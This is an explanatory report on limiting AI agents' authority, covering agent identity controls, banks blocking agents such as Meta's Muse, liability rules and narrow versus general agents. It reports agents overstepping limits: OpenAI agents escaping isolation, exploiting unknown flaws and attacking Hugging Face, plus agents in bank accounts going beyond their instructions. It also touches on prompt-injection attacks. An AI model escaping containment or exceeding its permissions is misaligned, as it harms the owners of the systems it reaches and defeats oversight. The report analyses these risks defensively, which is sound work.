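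Microsoft's products do not enforce all this automatically. Microsoft warns in its documentation that unless a customer sets an access policy, the system allows every request an agent makes for a login token, a temporary digital pass it needs to reach other services. Microsoft says such a customer has no enforced boundary on what autonomous AI can access. The agent's permissions still limit what it can do, but no further rule checks whether it should be using them at that moment.

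Microsoft blocks agents from some of the most powerful privileges, such as those covering an entire organisation. But a user can still let an agent read their whole mailbox. If the agent can also send messages, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, even though it has its own identity.

Agents' identities can also share a weakness, because companies create agents from a template that holds the login credentials for all of them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) warns that a thief who steals those credentials may be able to misuse every agent made from that template.

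Microsoft has a commercial interest in this approach. Abdo's post promotes the company's paid security products, and Brown notes that the software company ServiceNow has announced a similar product. Security specialists recommended least privilege long before anyone sold it for AI agents, so this interest doesn't make the advice wrong. But Microsoft gains if customers believe that buying more controls will let them deploy many agents safely, and it has less reason to suggest that some jobs may not need an agent.

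### Whether outside limits will hold

The July incident is the best evidence so far that stronger models could make outside limits harder to maintain. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and escaped again within days of OpenAI's repairs. An ordinary office assistant has no reason to search for such flaws, but a model capable of finding them might look for them if it met an obstacle or an attacker took control of it. OpenAI now says companies should never assume any single control is fully reliable.

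It recommends several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. If each of three controls had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. This works only if the failures are independent. In OpenAI's test environment, the same software server helped to keep the agents away from the internet and was also a place where they could leave each other messages. Flaws in that one server undermined both kinds of isolation.

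Security researchers disagree about how new the lesson is. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new but the methods as familiar, and recommends old remedies such as isolating programs and watching for misused credentials. Both can be right, since even OpenAI, one of the best-resourced AI companies, had not applied those remedies well enough, and an ordinary business could easily do worse.

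The case for outside limits is that they let a company use a strong model without trusting it very much. Nadella writes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least". A more capable model may judge expense claims better, but it gains no extra authority. If the company's payroll is on a separate system with no connection to the agent, the agent would have to break into several well-defended computers to reach it. OpenAI's agents, in contrast, had command lines, a shared server and plenty of time to explore. An expense agent limited to three actions has far fewer ways to look for flaws, and is close to a narrow tool with a general model inside.

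That makes the limits easier to maintain for routine office work than for coding or research, where agents need broad freedom to run programs. Banks have taken a stricter position on outside agents acting in their customers' accounts.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far stronger than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

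OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, since a model OpenAI had never released was behind most of the attack.

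## JPMorgan, Meta's Muse and who may act in a bank account

On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, said it would not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or act in them. In the earlier cases, whoever deployed an agent chose how much authority to give it. A customer may want an agent to pay her bills, but the bank also has a say because it runs the account and may have to refund her if a thief gets in.

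### How Muse reaches a bank account

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in web forms and negotiate on its user's behalf. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta designed it for billions of people, and it requires no technical experience.

Muse can reach a user's finances through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other apps, or through its own web browser. McGuirk (2026), in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, says users can share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information from more than 12,000 financial institutions and apps, and can manage those connections on Plaid's website. If a user gives Muse her bank password, it can use the browser to log in as her and do most of what she could do on the bank's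 website.

Meta has built in several protections. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, and a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. It can pay with a card number that works only once, and it can use stored passwords without seeing them.

The password storage should stop a hijacked Muse from revealing a password, but not from misusing an account it has already logged in to. If the Sentinel relies on a model's judgment, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as auto mode's classifier. Meta's announcement gives no attack success rates. Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, was easier to hijack than Anthropic's models in the July comparison. But that test did not include the Sentinel, and Meta may have improved the model since.

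### What the banks block and allow

JPMorgan's ban leaves some access open. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, quotes a spokesperson who said the bank stops third-party agents that obtain customers' passwords but supports "secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers". A JPMorgan customer can therefore probably still let Muse read her balance through a provider such as Plaid, but Muse can't log in as her and pay a bill.

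Other firms announced similar limits within days. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) counts four large firms that set such limits in one week. Sunil (2026), in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*, quotes Citigroup on its limits, and Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, describes the rules at the broker Charles Schwab. Robinhood, an American trading app, and Scalable Capital, a German bank for investors, allow agents to do more.

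| Firm | What outside agents cannot do | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Log in with a customer's password, send money or pay bills | Read some data through open banking providers |
| Citigroup | Log in, or make transactions on its digital platforms | Read limited data through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Move customers' money by themselves | Read balances through authorised connections |
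| Charles Schwab | Log in without Schwab's permission, or move money | Read data, and sometimes trade, through connections Schwab controls |
| Scalable Capital | Make payments or withdraw money | Analyse investments and place trades the user has approved |
| Robinhood | Trade anything except shares (as of June) | Trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each one |

The banks have published little evidence of harm. Axios reported on 22 October that large banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The customers had shared their passwords, but some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions and some had contacted the banks' call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Morgan Stanley, which now blocks outside agents, said it had seen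 no rogue agents on its platforms. None of these reports describes a customer losing money. The fear of "rogue agents" comes partly from incidents elsewhere, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

Schwab's figures suggest that few clients have tried to use agents in their accounts. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm might block a particular agent 30 to 50 times a week, a tiny number for a broker with tens of millions of accounts. He concludes that clients have little interest in handing their finances to agents. His conclusion may be premature, because Muse was only weeks old and people whose agent fails to log in may not try again. The count also excludes any agents that Schwab failed to detect.

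Survey evidence on demand is mixed. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money, but they are hardly typical customers. Another PYMNTS article, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), reports that only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment details.

### A password or a limited pass

A bank's website treats anyone who enters the right password as the customer and lets them do everything the customer can. An agent with the password therefore gets the customer's full authority, even if she asked it only to check her balance. Mon Guide Finance's *JPMorgan, Schwab, Citi* (2026) points out that the bank has trouble telling the agent from an intruder, because in both cases a program logs in with valid details.

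The bank can guess whether the customer or her agent is using the account from signs such as typing speed or the computer's location, but it will sometimes mistake either one for the other. It can lower the account's payment limit, which would also restrict the customer. It could send a code to her phone or email before each payment, but an agent that reads her messages might be able to read the code too.

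The alternative is to let the agent connect through an interface that the bank has built for other software. The process usually works like this:

1. The app sends the customer to her bank's own website, where she signs in. The app never receives her password.
2. She chooses which accounts to share, and the bank shows her what the app is asking to do.
3. The bank gives the app a token, a long code that works only for that app and those permissions.
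4. The app sends the token with every request. If the token covers only reading, the bank's software refuses a payment.
5. The customer or the bank can cancel the token at any time without changing her password.

*Add financial insights to your agent*, from the payments company Stripe, shows how narrow such permissions can be. An agent's developer must register with Stripe before the agent may request balances or transactions from outside bank accounts. Without registration, the agent can request only permission to read transactions in the customer's account with Link, Stripe's digital wallet.

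The refusal in step 4 is a deterministic control, so it holds even if the agent's developer has made a mistake. With a shared password, the agent's limits exist only in the developer's software. Meta may well stop Muse from making a payment its user has not approved, but the bank cannot check this and has no safeguard of its own if Meta's fails.

Muse's password storage does not solve this problem, because the bank still receives an ordinary login. In September, Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, saying that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says it does store them, in a secure place that Muse cannot read. Neither Amazon nor a bank can inspect that storage.

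Schwab is building connections to AI models using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other services. Schwab decides which functions a model can use, so a model can't transfer money if the connection has no transfer function. Wurster said this gives the firm control over "that entire experience". Schwab has limited Claude for Financial Advisors, a version of Anthropic's assistant, to read-only access. Some clients already trade through language models, but Schwab does not let those models move money.

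Read-only access protects a customer's money much better than her privacy. Bank transactions can reveal a person's employer, clinic, debts and daily routine. If Muse reads them through Plaid, reads email from strangers and can send messages, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (March 2026) recommends lighter controls for "confined, read-only agents" and strict, continuous ones for agents with the full trifecta. Muse is not confined, even if its link to a bank is read-only. The bank can't remove this privacy risk without withholding the data.

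### Who pays for a wrong payment

American customers get much of their protection from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. A customer whose card or access code is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, and possibly more if she does not report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it.

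The rule makes an exception for anyone to whom the customer gave her card or code. That person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this holds even if the person exceeds her instructions. If she lends her card to a cousin to withdraw $100 and he takes $1,000, she bears the whole loss.

Regulators wrote this exception for people and organisations and did not mention AI agents. If Muse pays the wrong person, a court might treat Muse as the customer's tool, so that she made the payment herself, or it might treat Meta as the organisation to which she gave her password. She would probably bear the loss in either case.

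On JPMorgan's October earnings call, chief executive Jamie Dimon and finance chief Jeremy Barnum similarly warned that customers could be liable if an agent using their login details did something they did not want. Mon Guide Finance, relying on another outlet's account of the call, reports that Dimon described this as a transfer of liability. That description is accurate compared with an ordinary theft, because the customer could lose thousands of dollars instead of $50. But the exception existed long before AI agents, so JPMorgan did not need a new rule to give this warning.

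It is less clear who would pay if an attacker used planted text to make the agent send money. The customer could argue that the attacker started the transfer without her permission. The commentary supports customers in a related situation, since it treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or code by fraud. The bank could answer that the order came from an agent to which she had willingly given her password. Regulation E does not settle the dispute. Mon Guide Finance says that American law has no clear answer on agents' mistakes and that Congress is debating the question.

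This uncertainty gives banks a reason to keep agents out. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that banks are rewriting their terms to ban agents. However, customers cannot waive their rights under Regulation E, and carelessness does not raise the limits on what they can lose. If courts decide that transfers made by hijacked agents are unauthorised, banks will have to refund losses caused by software they never examined, whatever their terms say.

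Investors have less protection because Regulation E generally excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities. Someone whose agent makes a bad trade would have to rely on other rules or their contract with the broker.

The customer might also claim against the agent's developer, depending on its terms. Purchases that Muse makes through Link come with cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns. This cover may help if Muse orders the wrong shoes, but not if it sends a rent payment to the wrong person.

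Bank of America is writing rules on liability with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. In principle, the loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it. If the agent misread a clear request, that is probably the developer, and if the bank ignored a token's limits, it is the bank. Tokens would make these rules practical because the bank's records would show which agent made a request and what the customer had allowed, whereas with a shared password they show only that the customer logged in.

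### The security case for keeping agents out

Bank payments are a bad place to discover an agent's weaknesses, because money sent to a thief can be hard to recover and the loss can ruin a household. The bank can't count on customers to catch mistakes, since people tend to approve requests without reading them carefully.

The bank would also have to cope with every agent its customers chose, not just the best ones. Dimon said there "could be thousands of them". As an invented example, if 1,000 agents had access and each had a 0.5% chance per year of developing a serious flaw, the bank should expect five such flaws a year. A bank might therefore refuse all agents even if most of them are well made. A flaw in one popular agent could also expose many accounts at once.

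Dimon also asked regulators to prepare for the effect of agents on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out money on demand. This risk does not depend on attackers. Banks lend out most of their deposits and rely on customers not all withdrawing at once. If millions of people used a few similar agents that reacted in the same way to a worrying headline or a better interest rate, deposits could leave within hours.

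JPMorgan's Barnum called password sharing insecure and said the bank was working on a safer way to support agents. On this view, the ban protects customers until the bank can offer a connection it controls.

### The competition case against the ban

Large banks pay very little interest on a lot of the money they hold, and customers leave it there because moving it is a nuisance. A hypothetical customer with $20,000 in an account paying 0.01% earns $2 a year, but would earn $700 at 3.5%. An agent that compared rates every night and moved the money would earn her an extra $698 a year, mostly at the bank's expense.

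The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK. Sunil relays a Financial Times report that banks worry about agents moving idle cash to accounts with better returns. Shares in the brokers Schwab and LPL Financial also fell more than 6% in one session on investors' fears about Muse.

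JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, which automatically moves money between a customer's JPMorgan accounts. The customer may get a better return, but the money stays with the bank. Schwab is similarly directing investors to Charley, an AI assistant it introduced in late September.

JPMorgan can't object to autonomy as such, because it plans to use autonomous agents itself. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reports that the bank planned to introduce agents later in the year that could run for an hour or two without help. It expects them eventually to work for days or weeks. Its existing AI tools analyze markets and clients' investments overnight, and the bank credits them with a 20% rise in gross sales in private banking.

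In an earlier dispute, in 2025, JPMorgan fought with Plaid over the data Plaid collected from the bank's systems. JPMorgan had found that only 13% of the requests for data came from customers making transactions. Plaid eventually agreed to pay JPMorgan for access. The bank had a fair complaint about the cost of answering so many requests, but a company that controls the only safe way to get customer data can also charge its competitors for access.

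### Weighing the two

Both cases are strong, and the same bank can have both motives. Password sharing is insecure whoever profits from a ban, so the banks are right to stop it. They also have a security reason to treat their own products differently. JPMorgan sets its internal agents' permissions, keeps the records and can shut the agents down, none of which it can do with Muse. Smart Cash is a narrow tool, and if it makes a mistake, the money is still in one of the customer's accounts at the same bank.

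The banks' motives will be easier to judge once they have built controlled connections. An outside agent could then have the same narrow authority as Smart Cash, and JPMorgan would have little security reason to refuse it. A harder test would be whether banks let an agent move money only to the customer's own verified account at another bank. This is one of the safest payments an agent could make, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could move her savings to that account but could not take them without breaking into it as well. It is also the payment that most threatens banks' cheap deposits.

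If a bank lets agents pay approved shops but not move savings to a competitor, fear of theft will be a poor explanation for the restriction. The bank could still reasonably worry about a sudden rush of withdrawals, but a daily limit or a short delay could reduce that risk without a ban. So far the large banks have committed only to letting agents read account information, which doesn't show what their motives are.

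### Agents that can trade but not withdraw

Scalable Capital shows that a firm can let agents do useful financial work without giving them full control. In August it opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A user can ask one of these assistants to study her portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade. She must approve each trade, and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money.

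This removes the simplest way to steal. A planted instruction might lead the assistant to recommend a bad investment, and a careless user might approve it, but the assistant can't send the user's savings to the attacker. A criminal who owned an obscure share could still profit if many assistants recommended it. User approval should also work better for occasional trades than for a long series of coding commands.

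Robinhood has gone further and, since May, has let customers connect agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval for each transaction. Its executives are cautious about how much people will use these agents. Steve Quirk, its chief brokerage officer, said in June that far more customers use AI to understand the market or find opportunities, and then invest by themselves or through a managed portfolio. Robb Baldwin, who runs Robinhood's business for financial advisers, said current rules do not let advisers hire an AI agent to manage clients' money.

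Scalable Capital's arrangement gives up little for someone investing for retirement, who rarely needs an agent to withdraw money and can do it herself when the time comes. It would suit household bills less well, because they require payments to other people. For those, a bank could let the agent pay only companies the customer has already approved, up to a monthly limit. A hijacked agent might then overpay the electricity company, which is much easier to put right than a transfer to a thief.

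### Identifying an agent

When Hong asked whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks blocked it, Meta declined to comment and pointed to Poppy, a "Personal Agent Protocol" it is developing with Sierra, which makes AI for customer service. The protocol would set out how a personal agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and works with the company on tasks from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage.

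Poppy could let banks tell agents, customers and intruders apart. A bank that knew it was dealing with Muse could give it fewer permissions than the customer has, log its actions separately, and block only Muse if Meta reported a flaw. Call centres would benefit too, since some AI agents have already contacted them on customers' behalf.

Identification does not make an agent safe, though. A hijacked Muse would still identify itself correctly as Muse, so the bank would need firm limits on what Muse could do. Deceptive or badly made agents could also ignore the protocol and log in with a password, so banks would have to keep looking for them. Meta also has an interest in a standard that admits its own agent, while banks will want to decide for themselves which agents to admit.

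The large firms had not relaxed their position by the end of October. Wurster told financial advisers on 28 October that Schwab was still blocking unauthorised logins while it built its own connections. But some competitors see a chance to win customers. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that what an agent such as Muse can do with a customer's money now depends heavily on her bank. If enough people move their accounts for that reason, the large banks will have a commercial motive to give agents access. Meanwhile, the customers who trust agents most would gather at smaller banks, which generally have less to spend on security.

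## What companies deploy and what narrowness costs them

The banks' rules cover other companies' agents, but many firms also choose to keep tight limits on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 about how the agents they build work. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in regular use or in trials with real users, in fields from banking to healthcare. Most of the researchers work at universities, and others work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Both companies helped fund the work, along with Google, Amazon, Intel and several others.

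### Short tasks with fixed steps

In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. A step could be looking up a record or calling another program. Agents still in research or early development tended to run longer, which suggests that developers cut autonomy as they prepare a system for real use.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 had set the order of the work in advance. One team's agent helps clinics get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The team set these stages, and the model decides how to carry out each one. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox where other software tested its code.

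People also did most of the checking. Experts or users checked the output of 74% of the systems, while 52% used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of the results. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no standard set of test tasks. Such tests are hard to write for work like insurance approvals, where a mistake may go unnoticed until a patient's treatment is delayed or someone loses money.

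Teams kept their agents simple mainly to make them reliable, because an agent that makes many choices in a row on its own is hard to predict and test. Speed mattered less than Branwen's argument about competition suggests. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said this was still about ten times faster than a person.

In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential data, but the interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security, which they mostly left to the system's overall design. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three kept them in sandboxes or simulated environments. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

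Such limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they do much less to stop leaks, as EchoLeak showed.

Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, so the sample may overrepresent skilled teams whose projects succeeded. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and only about 30 answered the questions on checking and confidential data. The interviews ended in the month Steinberger released OpenClaw, so they don't cover how firms responded to the agents of 2026.

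### General models in narrow jobs

A tool can be narrow because of its model or because of the job the model is given. A narrow model has learned one kind of task, such as sorting invoices, and can do little else. A general model could also write poetry or software, but in a narrow job, the program around it supplies only invoices and accepts only a few actions. Both count as narrow tools because the system as a whole is limited in either case.

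Firms mostly choose general models for narrow jobs. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, mainly the best available from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 used models without further training. Teams said that specially trained models took a lot of work and needed expensive retraining whenever the underlying model changed. The other three teams used open models, either to save money on very large workloads or because regulations stopped them from sharing data with an outside provider.

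A strong general model is usually better than a weaker one at resisting planted instructions, which is why OpenClaw's documentation advises against weaker models. But it is also better at exploiting flaws in the surrounding software, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A company can also widen a general model's job by changing its permissions, so an invoice reader may gradually gain access to email and payments, whereas a model that understands only invoices would be of little use with either.

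### Fixed steps in Salesforce's Agentforce

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, moved in the same direction with Agentforce, the product that leaked sales leads through an expired web domain. Salesforce says that in the earlier version, the model made every decision as it went, from interpreting a request to choosing the next action, so the same request could lead to different actions on different days. Salesforce considers this acceptable for many conversations, but not for approving a loan or deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

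In October 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced Agent Script, a language in which developers specify which steps are fixed and which the model may decide. A shop's refund agent, for example, could be required to check the customer's identity and the order date before it paid anything. The model would interpret the complaint and write the reply, but it could not skip the checks, whatever the customer said. Salesforce recommends small, separate scripts for tasks such as identity checks.

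Errors add up over many steps, which helps explain the change. Salesforce Ben, a trade site, reports that chief executive Marc Benioff put the accuracy of the company's agents at about 93%. If each step of a task had a 93% chance of being right, and later steps never corrected earlier mistakes, the chance of completing five steps correctly would be

0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70

For ten steps it would be about 0.48. Moving some steps into ordinary software removes the model's errors from those steps. Salesforce also had trouble with its own agent, whose behaviour drifted in live use. The company says it adjusted the agent's instructions so that the agent could give customers useful advice without sending business to competitors.

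Some observers took the change as a sign that Salesforce was losing confidence in language models. Salesforce denies that it is returning to older automation or moving away from AI, and it advises developers against rigid chatbots. The denial is fair, since the model still interprets requests and makes some decisions. But because Salesforce is describing its own product, its account is better evidence of what it thinks customers want than of how well the new version works.

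Like most of the interviewed teams, Salesforce mainly wanted consistent results. Fixed steps would have prevented the earlier leak only if they had also limited what the model could read or what links it could put in its answer.

### Surveys from 2026

Firms have given AI more authority since then. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey, published in October, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said AI at their organisations now decides or does things that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

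The 70% measures a change in authority, so a company that used to approve every password reset and now lets an agent handle them would count, even if a person still approved everything else. For riskier work, only 29% of respondents to the same survey were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or removing access permissions, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. The survey's sponsor, Illumio, sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

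*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne. The article names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% of managers said their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval. The figure was 56% for robotic process automation, which repeats fixed office routines and is often a narrow tool. That is about the same as for the other four kinds, so the survey is weak evidence of how much freedom companies give general agents in particular.

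A survey by the news site VentureBeat points the other way. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compares its July and August results for organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to, fell from 75% to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. But VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected groups of readers each month, and only 140 people answered in August, so some of the change may come from who answered.

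Another VentureBeat result helps explain the caution. Among organisations that test AI before release, 61% said at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Firms can also want both autonomy and human approval. In a survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software, 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT, yet 77% required human approval, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026).

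Companies seem worse at limiting what agents can reach than at deciding when a person should approve an action. In an Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, sells protection for AI agents. According to TechInformed, 65% said an agent had gone beyond its intended task or access, including 29% who said this had a measurable impact and 36% who caught the problem before it did.

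Cequence benefits from alarming results, but its respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own companies' failings. Illumio's survey shows a similar gap. Most respondents said that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only a quarter named explicitly defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. He says companies plan to tighten the limits later but rarely do.

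### Small models and falling prices

One argument for narrow systems is that they cost less to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that most of the calls an agent makes to its model are simple and repetitive. A call might turn a request into a command in a fixed format or summarise a standard document. A company that uses a large general model for such calls is paying for ability it doesn't need.

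The paper defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 this covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain the smaller model for a new task overnight.

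To make the switch, a company would record its agent's calls, remove sensitive data, group similar calls together and train a small model for each group. A large model would still handle difficult calls. The researchers estimate that small models could reliably handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on what the agents do, and did not build and test the replacements.

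Suppose all calls cost the same and a share *r* of them moves to a model that costs 1/*k* as much. The fraction of the original bill that remains is

(1 − *r*) + *r*/*k*

If 60% of calls move to a model that is 20 times cheaper, the company still pays 43% of its old bill. Even a free small model could not save more than 60%, because the difficult calls would still go to the large one.

A company can run a small model on its own computers without sending the data to an outside provider. But training the model takes 10,000 to 100,000 recorded calls, which may contain the messages or medical records the company wants to protect. If the small model is easier to hijack, it also needs tighter limits on what it can do.

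One objection the paper addresses is that large models will do better even at narrow tasks because they understand language better. The researchers reply that extra training can make a small model reliable enough, and that agents often break work into parts too simple for the difference to matter. Another objection is that large providers spread their costs across many customers and keep their machines busy, while a company running its own model needs specialist staff and may leave the hardware idle. The researchers accept that this could cancel out the savings and consider the question open.

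Falling prices weaken the cost argument further. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses five benchmarks to estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from a test of PhD-level science. Scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for about four hundredths of a cent a question.

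If a large model costs $1 per task and a small one costs 5 cents, the small one saves 95 cents per task. If both prices fall 13-fold, the small model is still 20 times cheaper, but it saves only about 7 cents. Few companies would redesign a system for that saving if each task already saves several dollars of an employee's time. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of doctors and senior engineers.

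Other researchers find much smaller savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculates that the price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more text on each one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the yearly price drop that range from about threefold to a thousandfold. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, but many buyers switch to newer models that do more work on each task. A company with a narrow, unchanging job can benefit from the price drop Epoch AI measured, even if it uses a general model.

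Cheaper models can also be less secure. In Anthropic's July comparison, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. So the price of a given science score may fall faster than the price of a given level of resistance to attack.

### What a general agent adds

A general agent can reduce the number of connections a company needs between tools and data. If a company has ten narrow tools and each needs access to three systems, its staff must set up and maintain 30 connections. One agent that works across ten systems needs only ten. But someone who hijacks the agent may reach all ten systems, rather than the three that a narrow tool can access.

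General agents can also handle tasks that nobody foresaw. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a month. Three common types account for 200 requests each, and 200 rare types account for two each. A narrow tool that costs $3,000 to build and saves $8 a task pays for itself after 375 tasks. That takes less than two months for a common type but more than 15 years for a rare one. A general agent could attempt the rare requests without a separate tool for each type.

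Coding agents may narrow this gap by making tools cheaper to build. At $100 each, even a tool for a rare type would pay for itself in about six months. But someone would still have to decide what each of the 200 tools may read and do.

A third advantage is that general agents can improve with each new model. A general model used for a narrow job can be upgraded in the same way, so this is mainly a reason to avoid narrow models. New models can also break an agent, and one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep older models running for this reason.

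There is some evidence that companies benefit from giving agents more freedom. Anthropic, for example, reports a 25% increase in code changes among business customers using auto mode. The benefit depends on the task and on whether other organisations cooperate. A general agent that can manage a company's finances loses much of its advantage if the company's bank only allows it to read the balance.

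If approved tools are too narrow, employees may also use general ones without permission. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company uploads company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, Pogorelec reports. The manager told Vanson Bourne's researchers that "blocking access doesn't work". A narrow tool may therefore protect less data than its permissions suggest if employees use other tools for the rest of their work.

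### When a general agent is worth the risk

An example with invented figures shows how these costs and benefits combine. Suppose a general agent saves $20 a task, and a breach would cost $5 million because it can reach so much. A narrow tool saves only $8, but a breach would cost $50,000. If *S* is the saving per task, *L* the loss from a breach and *p* the chance that a task leads to one, the average gain per task is

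*S* − *pL*

The gain is zero when *p* = *S*/*L*, so the general agent breaks even at one breach in 250,000 tasks and the narrow tool at one in 6,250.

To be the better choice, the general agent has to do more than break even, because the narrow tool also saves money. If both have the same breach rate, the general agent is better only when

20 − 5,000,000*p* > 8 − 50,000*p*

which means fewer than one breach in 412,500 tasks. At one in 300,000, for instance, the general agent gains $3.33 a task on average and the narrow tool gains $7.83. The table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes.

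| Changed assumption | The general agent is better if it has fewer breaches than one in |
|---|---|
| None | 412,500 tasks |
| A breach of the general agent costs $500,000 | 37,500 |
| A breach of the general agent costs $50 million | 4.2 million |
| The general agent saves $40 a task | 155,000 |
| The narrow tool saves $15 a task | 990,000 |
| The narrow tool can do only 40% of the tasks | 296,000 |
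| The narrow tool has ten times as many breaches as the general agent | 375,000 |
| Model prices fall 13-fold, from $1 a task for the general agent and 5 cents for the narrow tool | 384,000 |

Whether a general agent is worth using depends most on the size of its worst loss. Cutting that loss from $5 million to $500,000 makes the agent worth using at a breach rate 11 times higher, whereas a 13-fold fall in model prices barely changes the highest acceptable rate. A company that wants an agent for varied work may therefore gain more from restricting the agent's payments and access to records than from finding a cheaper model.

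The breach rate here is the share of all tasks that end in a breach, which is lower than the attack success rate in a security test because most tasks contain no attack. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and 0.2% of attacks succeed, there is one breach in 500,000 tasks, and the general agent is the better choice under the original assumptions. If 1% succeed, there is one breach in 100,000 tasks, and the general agent loses an average of $30 a task while the narrow tool still gains $7.50.

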